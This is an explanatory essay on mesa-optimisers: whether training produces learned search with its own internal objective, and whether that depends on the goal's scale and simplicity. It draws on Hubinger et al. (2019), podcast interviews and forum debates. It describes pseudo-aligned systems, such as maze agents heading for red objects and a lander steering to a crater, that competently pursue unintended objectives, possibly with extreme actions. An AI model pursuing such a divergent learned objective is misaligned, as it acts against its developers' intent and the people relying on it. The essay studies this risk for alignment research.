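# How likely mesa-optimisers are, and whether it depends on the goal

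## What a mesa-optimiser is and what the question asks

A mesa-optimiser is a machine-learning model that has learned through training, rather than been programmed, to search among possible actions or plans for one that scores well on an objective it represents internally. Engineers choose an architecture, usually a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters, and a training process changes those values until the network's outputs score well. That score doesn't determine what procedure the trained network uses, which might be a search, a large collection of learned rules, or some mixture that fits neither description well. Researchers disagree about which of these training tends to produce, and about whether the answer depends on the goal, particularly how far it reaches in time and space and how simple it is.

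The name comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), who took *mesa* as the Greek opposite of *meta*. A meta-optimiser is one level above a training process and tunes it, whereas a mesa-optimiser is one level below and is something the process produces.

### The 2019 definitions

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function (a rule that gives each option a score) explicitly represented inside the system. Training meets this definition because it searches among parameter values, so the training process is called the *base optimiser*. It is usually gradient descent, which changes the parameters in many small steps, each in a direction that improves the score. The *base objective*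 is the criterion that the base optimiser applies. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, this is generally the total reward the system can expect. If the trained model is also an optimiser, it is a *mesa-optimiser*, and the criterion in its own search is the *mesa-objective*. Programmers specify only the base objective. The mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to yield good performance during training.

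Two lines of mathematics put the relation compactly. Write θ for the model's parameters and π for a policy, meaning a complete way of choosing actions in response to situations. Then

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta} \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right], \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right].$$

The right-hand expression describes the model, which selects the policy that scores best on its own objective, the mesa-objective. This is an idealisation, since real searches are imperfect. The left-hand expression describes training, which selects the parameters whose policy scores best on the base objective. Training scores only the policy, so any two mesa-objectives that produce the same behaviour in training get the same score.

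A bottle cap is not an optimiser under this definition. It keeps water in the bottle well, but it runs no optimisation algorithm. The optimiser was the designer, who searched through possible shapes for one that would work. According to Hubinger and colleagues, most image classifiers are not optimisers either. Gradient descent has optimised them for low error, but they do not in general optimise anything themselves. The term "mesa-optimiser" refers to the network itself, when the algorithm it implements is a search, and not to a smaller agent inside the network.

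On this definition, behaviour alone cannot show that a system is an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues use a separate term, *behavioural objective*, for the goal that an observer would infer from watching a system act. Even a bottle cap has one, but it amounts to "behave like a bottle cap" and doesn't help predict anything new. Evan Hubinger, the paper's first author, defended the definition in 2021 on AXRP, Daniel Filan's interview podcast about AI safety research. A model that searches and a model that follows heuristics can act identically throughout training and then behave differently in a new situation. Hubinger argued that which of them training produces depends on its *inductive bias*, its tendency to favour some solutions over others that perform equally well, and that one cannot reason about this bias without some idea of what the solutions look like inside. Filan objected that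 gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour, and that researchers can say very little about the insides of networks. Hubinger agreed with both points. The definition makes theoretical arguments possible, but they have remained hard to check.

The paper's other illustration is biological evolution. To a first approximation, natural selection favours organisms with high inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly their success in passing on their genes, directly and through relatives. Plants carry out responses that selection has tuned in advance. Humans also plan, and their plans tend to aim at food, resources, company and mates rather than at spreading their genes. A person who decides not to have children may achieve their own goals despite having low genetic fitness. In the paper's terms, evolution is the base optimiser and human brains are mesa-optimisers with a different objective.

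Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not expect the analogy with evolution to survive intense scrutiny, and offer it as an illustration and, to some extent, an existence proof. Hubinger was more cautious on AXRP. He called humans a "relatively non-central" example, accepted that people do much of what they do without deliberation, and warned that it is easy to go wrong by forgetting that humans are not machine-learning models. The human example shows that selection for an outcome can produce a planner, but we can't infer how likely that is from one lineage, shaped by a selection process quite unlike gradient descent.

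### Rules and routes

Suppose a company trains a delivery robot in a single town and rewards it for delivering parcels quickly. This training could produce two quite different robots with the same score.

One of the robots follows thousands of turning rules, such as going left at the church, or right at the river fork if the parcel is for the north side. Each rule is a *heuristic*, which links a situation to an action without comparing alternatives. Good routes were found during training, and the robot stores the results.

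The other robot carries an internal map of the streets, with estimates of how long each takes to drive. The map is a *world model*, a representation of how the robot's surroundings are arranged and what different actions would lead to. For each parcel, the robot does a *search*: it generates several candidate routes, uses the map to estimate how long each would take, and drives the quickest. Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, similarly defines search as a process that evaluates a number of candidates before returning the best one, and adds that a process is more search-like the more candidates it considers. His central examples include A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. His counter-example is a thermostat, which measures the gap between the actual and desired temperature and acts on it directly.

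The map-using robot also has an *explicit representation* of its goal, a stored destination that it uses when comparing routes. If someone replaced that destination with another address, the same machinery would take the parcel there instead. The rule-following robot has no stored destination. Its tendency to reach the right address is spread across thousands of rules, so anyone who wanted to redirect it would have to change many of them.

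A world model and a search are different things, though they are easy to confuse. The rule-following robot might use an accurate map to work out where it is, then look up the turn for that spot. So a researcher who finds a map inside a network has found one ingredient of route planning, but has not yet shown that the network plans. A robot might also combine search with rules, comparing a handful of routes and relying on learned rules to ignore the rest. Some researchers doubt that "optimiser" is a yes-or-no property.

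### Why it matters which robot training produces

If a bridge is closed, the rule-following robot drives up to the barrier, while the map-using robot removes the bridge from its map and compares the remaining routes. Only the map-using robot could use a map of an unfamiliar city. This flexibility makes search attractive, but it is also worrying because the same search process will work just as flexibly for an objective that nobody intended.

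Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained in mazes to reach a door. Every door in training is red, so an agent trying to reach a door earns the same reward as one trying to reach something red. In mazes with blue doors and other objects that are red, the agent may still go to the doors, fail altogether, or navigate expertly to the red objects. They call a mesa-optimiser *pseudo-aligned* when its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but would differ from it elsewhere. The delivery robot could go wrong in the same way. If every address in the training town had a yellow parcel locker by the door, its search might score routes by how soon they reach a yellow locker. In a city with yellow grit bins, it would plan excellent routes to the bins, avoiding roadworks and closed bridges.

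The *inner alignment problem*, a term from the 2019 paper, is to bring the mesa-objective into line with the base objective. The *outer alignment problem* is to make the base objective match what the programmers wanted. Even when nobody has made an obvious mistake about objectives, a model may also be running a powerful optimisation procedure that its programmers never meant it to run, and may take extreme actions as a result.

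On AXRP, Filan asked Hubinger why developers couldn't train a model on the same kinds of situation that it will meet in use. Hubinger answered that the world keeps changing, if only because the date advances, so the model's response to each new input depends partly on how it generalises. Continued training can correct errors after they happen, but he is concerned about errors too severe to correct.

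A system can also competently pursue the wrong thing without search. Matthew Barnett's *Malign generalization without internal search* (2020) describes a hypothetical lunar lander trained only with red landing pads, though the real marker of a pad is a pair of flags. The lander learns a short list of rules: if red ground is to the left, it runs the left thruster at 45% and the right at 50%; if red ground is to the right, it swaps those settings; and if red ground is directly below, it runs both at 35%. Faced with a blue pad and a red crater, it steers competently to the crater without ever comparing plans.

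Hubinger replied to Barnett that such cases are easy to construct for simple environments, but that optimisation still seemed to him necessary for capabilities "robust enough to pose a serious risk", though he was quite uncertain about this. Barnett's example does have this limit. The lander's skill carries over because the physics has not changed, and under different gravity its fixed thrust settings would fail for craters and pads alike. Barnett answered that a much larger agent could have the same structure, with an outer layer of fixed rules that call on sophisticated subroutines, some of which search. The rules would then misdirect the agent, while the subroutines would supply most of its competence. Hubinger regarded that as optimisation with an objective that switches between cases. On either description, evidence that a model does not search is at best partial reassurance about how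 it will generalise. The 2019 paper assumes that search gives a system enough structure for coherent objectives, but concedes that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for them.

### What "how likely" could mean

People who ask how likely mesa-optimisers are may mean different things. The weakest claim is that some search occurs somewhere in the model. A delivery robot that follows rules on the streets but compares a few manoeuvres when it parks would qualify. A stronger claim is that search drives most of the model's behaviour, as in a robot that plans every route. The strongest is that one stable objective guides that search across tasks and over time. A robot could plan everything it does and still not meet this condition if it optimised for speed on weekdays, smoothness when the parcel is fragile, and something else in the rain.

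Each claim includes the weaker ones, so it can be no more likely than they are. Evidence of search in one part of a network supports the weakest claim but may give little support to the others. Classical worries about a system that steers the world towards an unintended goal depend mainly on the strongest claim.

OpenAI Five, which was trained to play the team video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level, shows how the answers can differ for a single model. Anyone watching it would say it was trying to win, but Hubinger guessed on AXRP that it consisted largely of heuristics, with perhaps a little search and no very coherent internal objective. If he was right, the weakest claim is possibly true of OpenAI Five and the rest are probably false. Asked how often trained networks in general were mesa-optimisers, he said he had no idea, then guessed that most systems of the time lacked the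 necessary structure. Nobody had looked inside them closely enough to know, and his guess is weak evidence about the much more capable systems trained since.

### Long tasks, large goals and simple goals

The second half of the question, whether the likelihood depends on the goal, also needs clarifying, because discussions often conflate the length of the training task, the scale of the goal the model learns, and the simplicity of that goal.

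The length of the training task is the time, or the number of steps, between an action and the outcomes by which training judges it. A company sets this length when it decides whether to score its robot after each delivery or after a month of deliveries. The scale of the learned goal is how far away, in time and space, an effect can be and still influence the model's present choice. The two can differ in either direction. A robot trained on month-long schedules may simply head for the next stop, because a good rule for the next stop is enough to earn the monthly reward. A robot trained on ten-minute trips might learn the goal of getting as many parcels as possible delivered, anywhere and at any time, because nothing in those ten minutes penalised the broader goal. Humans are a loose precedent, since some work for outcomes centuries away that no selection pressure ever rewarded.

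A goal is simpler the more briefly it can be stated in concepts the model already has. Simplicity does not depend on the goal's scale. "Maximise the number of parcels ever delivered" is a vast goal that takes few words to state, while "leave this parcel where this particular customer would like it" is a local goal that would take very many words to spell out. A simple goal can also require complex behaviour. Checkmate takes a sentence or two to define but a great deal of skill to achieve. Because simplicity depends on the model's existing concepts, the same goal can be simple for one system and complicated for another. Hubinger and colleagues point out that evolution could specify an aversion to pain briefly, since pain bears directly on the brain's input, whereas a concern for genetic fitness would have required an inborn model of DNA, which early humans had no means of learning from experience.

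### The main views

There are three broad positions on when training produces mesa-optimisers. The first, which goes back to the 2019 paper, is that sufficiently varied and difficult tasks favour learned search, because a search procedure is compact and copes with situations that training never covered. Vendrov argues the opposite, that a network can do only a fixed amount of computation each time it runs, search uses this up, and gradient descent will usually produce heuristics that make better use of it. Others hold that trained networks blend search and heuristics so thoroughly that one should ask how much optimisation a model performs, and of what kind, instead of whether it is an optimiser.

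## The case that training favours learned search

Training can find good routes for a delivery robot in advance and store them as turning rules, or it can produce a robot that finds its own routes on the road. Hubinger and colleagues build their main argument on this distinction. They suppose that any given level of performance requires some minimum amount of optimisation, and ask whether the training process or the trained model can supply it more efficiently.

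*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of this part of the paper, measures optimisation in bits, where one bit is one halving of the set of remaining options. Picking one route out of 1,024 takes ten bits, because ten halvings leave a single route. The measure is awkward to apply to gradient descent, which doesn't visibly halve anything. One reader suggested in a comment on the post counting what fraction of all possible parameter settings would do as well as the trained model. If one in eight would, training has done three bits of work.

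In 2019, developers of many models used vastly more computation to train them than to run them. Hubinger and colleagues thought that this generally favoured doing the work in training, which leaves a network of well-tuned heuristics. Noughts and crosses is an extreme case, since a few simple rules are enough to play it perfectly. But this approach did not seem to scale to chess, Go and shogi, where the best programs of the time combined learned judgement with a hand-written tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. Hubinger and colleagues attributed this to how varied these games are and how much they branch. A search has to find a good move only for the current position, whereas training has to find rules that work in every position the model might meet.

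### A toy model of the trade-off

Suppose that the delivery robot will work in N towns, and that each town needs a completely different set of turning rules. Training has a budget of P bits of optimisation, roughly proportional to the number of training steps, and it can spend some of this on turning the robot into a searcher. Let x be the number of bits of optimisation that the robot then does for itself in each town, and f(x) the number of bits that training must spend to produce a robot capable of it. The remainder, P − f(x), goes into tuning the rules. Because rules for one town are useless in another, each town gets only 1/N of that remainder. The robot's own search does not have to be shared out like this, since the robot can direct all of it at whichever town it is in. So the total optimisation behind its behaviour in any one town is

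$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

The model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total as large as possible, without letting f(x) exceed P.

Hubinger and colleagues leave f unspecified. One simple choice is P = 100 and f(x) = x², which means each further bit of search takes more optimisation power than the one before. The slope of the total with respect to x is then 1 − 2x/N, which reaches zero at x = N/2.

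| Towns (N) | Best x | Tuning per town | Total per town | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

One bit of tuning helps in only one town, while one bit of search helps in all N, so more search is worth adding as long as the next bit takes less than N bits of tuning to produce. With two towns that is hardly ever true. Search supplies 1 bit out of 50.5, and the robot is a rule-follower for nearly all purposes. With ten towns search supplies 40% of the total, and with twenty it supplies everything. Producing the search then uses the whole training budget, so x stays at 10 however many towns are added. With a hundred towns, a robot without search would have only one bit per town.

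This gradual change comes from the assumption that each extra bit of search uses more of P than the last. If every bit uses the same amount, so that f(x) = kx, the total becomes P/N + x(1 − k/N). When N is below k, every bit of search lowers the total, so the best x is zero. When N is above k, every bit raises it, so training should produce as much search as P allows. With P = 100 and k = 10, a robot trained for nine towns does no search, and one trained for eleven relies on search entirely. So even in the toy model, the shape of f determines whether a little more variety in training produces a little more search or a complete switch to it, and nobody has measured that shape.

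Another weakness is that N is hard to count, as Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. They compare an environment that always has the same broad features but random details with one that has two very different categories of situation, each fairly uniform, and say it is unclear which has the larger N. They suggest holding the variety fixed at every level except one and asking what happens as that one changes. Separately, a longer horizon may also change N.

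The assumption that each situation needs a completely distinct policy is also very strong. One reader noted that GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, did well on many tasks while using the same policy of predicting the next word for all of them. When a single policy serves a thousand tasks, the relevant N is much smaller than a thousand. Finally, x is limited, because a trained model has only so much computation available when it runs. The paper also puts this limit in a footnote, but the main objection from fixed computation depends on it.

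### Does the cost of search depend on the environment?

The formula uses f(x) rather than f(x, N), so it assumes that producing a searcher is equally hard however varied the environment is. The paper's first justification was that optimisation is a general algorithm that looks the same wherever one applies it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the forum discussion that this sounded "blatantly false" unless only things like AIXI counted as optimisers, which would certainly exclude humans. AIXI is an idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, and nobody could build it.

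Shah's reasoning was that practical searches work well because they exploit the structure of particular problems. Finding the longest route through a network of one-way streets is very hard in general, but easy if it is impossible to drive in a loop. Deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by some choice of values for its variables is also hard in general, but easy for certain restricted kinds of formula. A search can exploit such structure only if knowledge of it is already built in, and in a trained model that knowledge has to come from training. Otherwise the search would have to redo work that training had already done. More varied environments would presumably require more such knowledge, so f should rise with N.

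Hubinger agreed that f would vary and said that the footnote should claim only relative independence, as the paper now does. He suspected that environments differ mostly in how much optimisation they require, and less in how hard it is to produce a system capable of a given amount. Shah had "the opposite intuition quite strongly", and they did not resolve the disagreement.

A small change to the worked example shows why this disagreement matters. Let f(x) = cx², where c reflects how demanding search is in that set of environments. The best x is then N/(2c). If c stays the same as N grows, x grows with N, as in the table. If c grows in proportion to N, say c = N/10, the best x is 5 for both ten and twenty towns, so extra variety produces no extra search. If c grows with the square of N, say c = N²/100, x falls from 5 to 2.5 as ten towns become twenty, so variety discourages search. Search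 can still be worth having in all of these cases, but diversity favours it only if c grows more slowly than N. Neither Shah nor Hubinger offered evidence on how fast c grows.

Another comment in the thread concerned how useful x is once the model has it. A search generalises well only if the searcher can tell which options are available, what each would lead to, and how good those consequences would be. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, can do the first two because its programmers gave it the exact rules of the game. In a messier environment, a learned search has to rely on a learned world model, and errors in that model could mislead the search precisely when the situation is new. The commenter added that the systems trained for Dota 2 and StarCraft did not use AlphaZero's approach, and seemed to do well with most of the optimisation done in training.

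The same commenter suspected that a large enough bundle of heuristics could play chess well with no search, and pointed to AlphaZero with its tree search switched off. One of the paper's authors believed this version played at about the level of an International Master, which is very strong but not superhuman, and suspected that its network was already doing some search internally. A third participant proposed a game in which heuristics look hopeless. It starts with an empty string of text. On each of ten turns, a player adds either A or B to the string, and a cryptographic scrambling function called SHA256 then replaces the whole string with its output. The first player wins if the final string, written in binary, begins with a 1. As far as anyone knows, the function's output has no pattern that a rule could exploit, so a player has to compute the branches. The sceptical commenter conceded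 the example and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but admitted not knowing how to define them. This seems to leave the disagreement unresolved, because it now depends on how closely the tasks that developers care about resemble the scrambling game.

### Variety and stored answers in regression

Experiments on a much simpler problem give some idea of the effect of variety in training. Raventós and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on linear regression. Each task is a hidden set of weights that turns inputs into outputs. The network sees several worked examples from one task and has to predict the next output. It could either memorise the weights of every training task and use the examples to identify the current one, or apply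 ridge regression, a general method that estimates the weights from the examples even if the task is new.

With few training tasks, the networks behaved like the memoriser. Above a threshold of fewer than 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks, they moved towards the general method and could solve new tasks about as well as possible, and significantly better than a perfect memoriser of the same tasks would have. Training longer on the same number of tasks pushed them further towards whichever method they were already approaching. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) derives a similar transition mathematically for a simplified transformer. The paper tracks the gap between the error on new tasks and the error on training tasks, which shrinks as the number of tasks grows relative to the number of dimensions in the problem.

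*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) disputes part of this. Raventós and colleagues had measured only a network's distance from the general method. The 2025 paper also measured its distance from the memoriser, over 100,000 training steps, and found that networks above the threshold kept getting closer to both. With 256 or 512 training tasks, they approached the memoriser faster. Such a network might eventually memorise, though this could take a very long time.

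The toy model gives a similar result. With the quadratic cost, the best x depends on N and not on P, provided the budget is large enough. More varied situations therefore favour a general method, while further training on the same situations adds stored answers. If the budget for ten towns rises from 100 bits to 1,000, the robot still does 5 bits of search in each town, but the tuning per town rises from 7.5 bits to 97.5.

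This analogy is fairly loose. Ridge regression is a general method, but a fixed formula can compute it without comparing candidate answers. It involves no plans and no goal in the outside world. The experiments support the idea that variety can shift a network from stored answers to a general procedure, but they provide almost no evidence about whether that procedure will be a search on harder problems.

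### Storing a route or storing a way to find one

The second argument in the 2019 paper, which doesn't depend on variety, is that training tends to favour simpler models, and a search procedure can be a very compact way of producing complicated behaviour. The model stores a method for finding a good policy instead of every detail of one. It also needs less built-in information about which features of its surroundings matter if it can work those out when it runs. Hubinger gave the same two reasons on AXRP in 2021, saying that search generalises well and is a relatively simple procedure.

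The paper's example is a model that receives a single long maze as input and has to output a path through it. Suppose the path passes 1,000 junctions, with four ways to go at each. Naming one of four options takes two bits, so storing the whole path takes 2,000 bits. Suppose also that a routine for solving any maze takes 600 bits, though this figure is made up and the real one would depend on the programming language. A training process that selected for the shortest adequate program would therefore produce a model that can solve any maze after training on only one. The stored path and the routine would be equally long for a maze with 300 junctions, and for one with 100 junctions the stored path would be shorter, at 200 bits. Storing the paths for ten mazes of the original size would take 20,000 bits, while the routine would still take 600.

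Compression helps most where the details vary widely but the same high-level approach works throughout. Hubinger and colleagues again give chess, Go and shogi as examples, since a tree search with good heuristics works in an enormous number of positions. Compression helps little where there is no structure to exploit, as when a classifier has to learn randomly assigned labels.

The maze also shows a gap in the argument. Keeping one hand on the right-hand wall will lead a walker from the entrance to the exit of any maze in which all the walls connect to the outer one. That rule is general, is probably much shorter than 600 bits, and never compares paths. It fails if the walls form separate islands in the wrong places, and it does badly if the score rewards short paths, so a search might still be the shortest program that does well enough. But a preference for compact programs favours general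 procedures over lists of answers, and it leads to search only when no shorter general procedure does well enough.

It is also unclear how far gradient descent prefers short programs. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) gives the usual reason to think it does. If a procedure needs only some of a network's parameters, the others can take almost any value without affecting it. Many parameter settings then implement that procedure, so training is more likely to find one.

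Ivan Vendrov disagreed in the comments. He thought that networks generalise because of weight decay, which keeps the sum of the squared parameters small during training, and that a small sum need not mean a short description. He also argued that if most parameters were free to vary, engineers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of ten to a hundred, but in practice performance dropped dramatically after a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a solution with even half its directions free would already be very broad, and that the free directions need not correspond to individual parameters that one could delete. He also sketched a mathematical argument that the two kinds of simplicity might be roughly equivalent, which Vendrov said would be a crux for him if it held up. Bushnaq's argument was only a sketch, and the compression argument is much weaker without something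 like it.

### Conditions that help or hinder

Even where a searching model would score best, training has to be able to reach it. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so there must be a path from the untrained network to the searching one along which performance rises more or less continuously. Hubinger and colleagues call this *reachability*, and worry that a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it brings any benefit. For example, a robot gains nothing from generating candidate routes if it can't yet tell which is quickest.

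If we add this to the toy model by requiring 36 bits for the first bit of search, on top of the x², search increases the total only when there are more than 12 towns. Even this is favourable to search, because it assumes that training uses the extra 36 bits whenever doing so would increase the total. Gradient descent can't use bits now for the sake of a later gain, because each step follows the slope at the current point. It might fail to find search even with a hundred towns, unless half-built versions are already useful. Perhaps they sometimes are. A robot that compares two ways round a parked van benefits a little, and could go on to compare three.

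The architecture also has to be able to express a search. A model that stores a separate answer for every possible input will never be a mesa-optimiser, however large it is. Hubinger and colleagues first called the relevant property *algorithmic range*, meaning the variety of procedures the model can learn, and later renamed it *model capacity* to avoid confusing machine-learning researchers. A reader objected that these are different properties, since a giant table has a great deal of capacity but hardly any range. The difference matters because range and size can have opposite effects. Greater range makes search easier to express, while a tight limit on size favours compact procedures, because training has to get more performance out of each parameter.

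Limited size is one source of simplicity bias. Another is an explicit penalty, such as a term in the training score that discourages large parameters, or a design that makes parts of the network share parameters. A third is the architecture's tendency to fit simple functions even without a penalty. According to Hubinger and colleagues, a stronger overall bias should favour compressed policies, including mesa-optimisers, more strongly.

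A penalty on running time instead works against search, because the model that stores its path through the maze only has to output it, while the model that searches may explore thousands of dead ends first. The penalty therefore favours doing the work during training and storing the result. Hubinger and colleagues expect pressure for short programs to encourage mesa-optimisers and pressure for fast ones to discourage them. They also conjecture, while calling the idea speculative, that a mesa-optimiser can be neither the shallowest nor the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem. As Vendrov points out, a network has a fixed amount of computation per run, which acts as a strict version of the time penalty.

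Memory relaxes that limit. A recurrent network can carry intermediate results from one step to the next, so it can continue a calculation that it couldn't finish in one step. The paper counts memory as a factor favouring learned search because it gives the search more time.

Natural selection acts on DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly. Hubinger and colleagues, whose paper made the comparison between evolution and training famous, suggest that this *information funnel* favoured compact designs for the brain and so perhaps favoured search. Gradient descent sets every parameter directly, so it does not face the same pressure. This is a further reason not to infer much about neural networks from the fact that evolution produced planners.

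Training data that includes human behaviour may also favour learned search. People often choose actions by comparing options, so a model that has to predict them will probably have to represent this process, and it might then use the same machinery to choose its own outputs. That would apply to any model trained on material that humans produced, including text. One reader tested this inference by applying it to other processes. A system that can reason about photosynthesis can't photosynthesise as a result, and reasoning about arithmetic probably uses different machinery from doing a sum. Perhaps optimisation is general enough for the inference to hold, but the paper doesn't show this.

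Shah raised another difficulty, that a model seems to contain an optimiser rather than be one if it consults some optimisation machinery to predict people and make plans. In terms of the delivery robot example, that would show that there is search somewhere in the model, but not that search drives most of what it does. Another participant suggested a reading that avoids this problem, in which the best way to imitate human reasoning is to become that kind of reasoner, goals included. They called the argument "pretty speculative" and thought it most plausible for distinctly human work such as writing fiction or judging court cases.

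Two of the paper's conditions suggest possible precautions. If varied tasks encourage learned search, developers could build many narrow systems instead of one general one. They could also write the search by hand and have the network learn only the objective, or the judgements that guide the search, which would leave less for a learned search to contribute. Neither precaution removes the risk of a wrong objective. A system with a hand-written search and a badly learned objective would still search competently for the wrong thing, though one commenter pointed out that programmers would at least know where in the system to find the objective.

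### General-purpose search

The discussion so far has treated search as needing a lot of computation, possibly more than a network can do. Wentworth thinks that many people overestimate how much it needs because they wrongly picture search as "babble and prune", in which a system generates complete plans, throws out the bad ones and tries again. This works terribly when there are many things to decide, because good plans are a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

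People don't usually plan like that. Someone who needs groceries might look at their calendar first, because free time is scarce, and choose the shop last, because one of the dozen shops is bound to be close. If they plan to buy frozen food, they'll want a slot at the end of the day so they can go straight home afterwards. They have ruled out a huge number of plans without considering any of them individually. Wentworth points out that even the A* route-finding algorithm doesn't compare complete routes. It solves smaller problems, such as how to reach places along the way, and uses heuristics to decide which to work on.

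Wentworth defines *general-purpose search* as a process that takes in a goal or problem from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it or scores well. This is broader than defining search as generating, evaluating and choosing among candidates, because it doesn't specify how the process works. Oliver Sourbut, who was otherwise enthusiastic about the post, objected that the definition seemed to include a standard matrix formula for fitting a line to data, which he would class as a powerful heuristic. Wentworth's definition is also narrower in one way than the 2019 definition, which requires only an objective explicitly represented inside the system. A search hard-wired to a single objective would meet the 2019 definition but not Wentworth's, because his process has to accept many different goals.

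Because the goal is an input, one can *retarget* the search by giving it a different goal. Wentworth argues that we should expect trained networks to have this property because search uses it internally. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it helps to find a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento first. A planner that could only head for Seattle would be useless for that leg, so the network would need separate planners for Sacramento, Portland and other intermediate stops. A planner that accepts any destination can call itself on each leg. If training favours compact solutions, it should favour the one reusable planner over a collection of specialised ones. The argument is therefore open to the same doubts about compression, but it adds a reason to expect the compact solution to take its goal as an input.

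Efficient search needs heuristics, and these are usually specialised, which might seem to make the search less general. Wentworth has two replies. The first is that there are general ways of producing heuristics. The best understood is *problem relaxation*, which means ignoring most of the constraints, solving the easier problem that remains, and using its solution as a guide to the full one. For instance, if you ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest path to the exit is a straight line, and the length of that line gives a rough idea of which corridors to try first in the real maze.

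Wentworth also replies that heuristics tend to depend on the environment and much less on the goal. Straight-line distance is a decent guide for road trips between almost any two cities. Finding a free slot first is a good way for a busy person to plan a meeting, a workout or a holiday. He explains that all the goals one might pursue in an environment face the same few constraints, such as limited time and money, or the layout of the roads. Stored solutions to common subproblems are reusable for similar reasons, so a network might rely heavily on both search and memory.

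Shah objects to the toy model on the grounds that an efficient searcher needs knowledge of its environment, which training has to supply. This is right, but if the same knowledge serves many goals, training has to supply it only once per environment. If N counts different goals in one environment, such as thousands of addresses in the same town, the amount of training that search requires should hardly rise with N, and Hubinger's assumption looks reasonable. That amount could rise steeply if N instead counts environments with different structures, unless the network also learns to generate new heuristics for itself through something like problem relaxation. So "diverse training" is probably too coarse a description for predicting whether a network will learn search, and varying the goals within a shared environment looks more favourable to search than varying the environments.

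Thane Ruthenis added in the comments that the world itself pushes agents towards generality. Agents often face new circumstances, for which they can't have memorised a response, and if failure is fatal, only those that can work one out survive. He suggested that training without repeated examples has some of the same effect.

Vendrov said that the post had moved him substantially towards expecting inner algorithms like A*, against his own earlier argument and despite the computation they require. He was persuaded by the argument from problem relaxation, but thought the argument from recursion applied only to recurrent networks, which reuse the same parameters, so a single stored routine can call itself. In one run of a transformer, the input passes through a fixed series of layers with different parameters, so a routine needed at several depths would have to exist in several copies. This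 removes much of the saving that was supposed to favour the reusable planner, at least in the architecture that most large models use.

Wentworth concludes that a system that learns general-purpose search late in training, after it has picked up many useful heuristics, could become much more capable quite suddenly. He also concludes that if the system's planner has a slot for the goal, engineers might be able to find that slot and insert a goal of their choosing. But a planner that accepts any goal could get its goals either from one stable objective, as in the classical worry about mesa-optimisers, or from a layer of fixed rules that switch the planner between targets, as in the agent that Barnett described to Hubinger.

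## The case that training favours heuristics

A planner that accepts any goal may be compact to store, but it has to plan again every time the model runs. Vendrov's argument in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* starts from this repeated computation. Gradient descent adjusts a network whose computation and memory per run are already fixed, and it moves towards whatever scores best within those limits, not towards the shortest program that does the job. Any operation the network uses to generate and compare options is one it can't use to produce a better answer directly.

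Vendrov suspects that people overrate search because they think about programs the way human programmers do. A programmer's time is expensive and computer time is cheap, so programmers like short programs, and the shortest program for a problem is usually some kind of search. His extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it is in order. It takes a couple of lines to write, but sorting ten different items takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average. Vendrov pictures gradient descent as working instead on a parallel computation with at most 50 steps in series, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. The best approximate solution within those limits might well be a diffuse bundle of heuristics, or something else humans have no good intuitions about.

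### Looking ahead on a fixed budget

Suppose a game-playing network can do a billion operations per move, and 30 moves are available at every turn. Looking four moves ahead leads to 30⁴ = 810,000 positions, which leaves about 1,235 operations for judging each one. That is roughly enough to connect the 64 squares of a chessboard to 19 artificial neurons. Looking five moves ahead would leave about 41 operations per position. A network that doesn't look ahead can use all one billion operations to judge the current position.

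Time and memory also limit search. An ordinary chess program needs little memory because it can examine positions one after another, but a network with only 50 serial steps can't examine 810,000 positions that way. It would have to examine them in parallel, and 100 kilobytes of memory is only about one bit per position. A large tree search therefore fits poorly into a single pass through such a network, even if the network could perform enough operations.

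The argument is much weaker for a network with computation to spare. Vendrov points out in the comments that gradient descent holds running time and memory fixed, so it does not select for fast programs. A network therefore loses nothing by using operations it doesn't need for anything else. For example, a big network learning to solve small mazes could use its spare operations to search through them. Search takes the place of a better direct policy only where more computation could still improve the direct policy.

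Vendrov allows for some exceptions. Randomised mazes have few regularities to exploit, so a direct policy gains little from the extra computation, and a bias towards simple programs could lead training to favour search. Future training methods might also have a bottleneck like the genome, for instance if developers spread training across many computers with slow connections between them.

He also limits the argument to search, which leaves out other things that people call optimisation. Gradient descent could still produce a network that represents outcomes and acts to bring them about through *control*, as a thermostat does. Controllers can be stacked. In a delivery robot, one might set the next street to aim for, another the speed, and another the angle of the wheels. Such a robot could persistently pursue an address, even the wrong one, without ever comparing two routes.

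### Search that considers only a few options

Wentworth replied that efficient search rarely works through complete plans. In the game example, if learned heuristics pick out three plausible moves at each turn, looking four moves ahead leads to 81 positions instead of 810,000. The network also has to pick out plausible moves in 40 positions, counting the current one. If it splits its billion operations equally between the two jobs, it has 12.5 million for each selection and about 6 million for each final judgement. This nearly removes the objection from computation, although most of the skill now lies in the heuristics.

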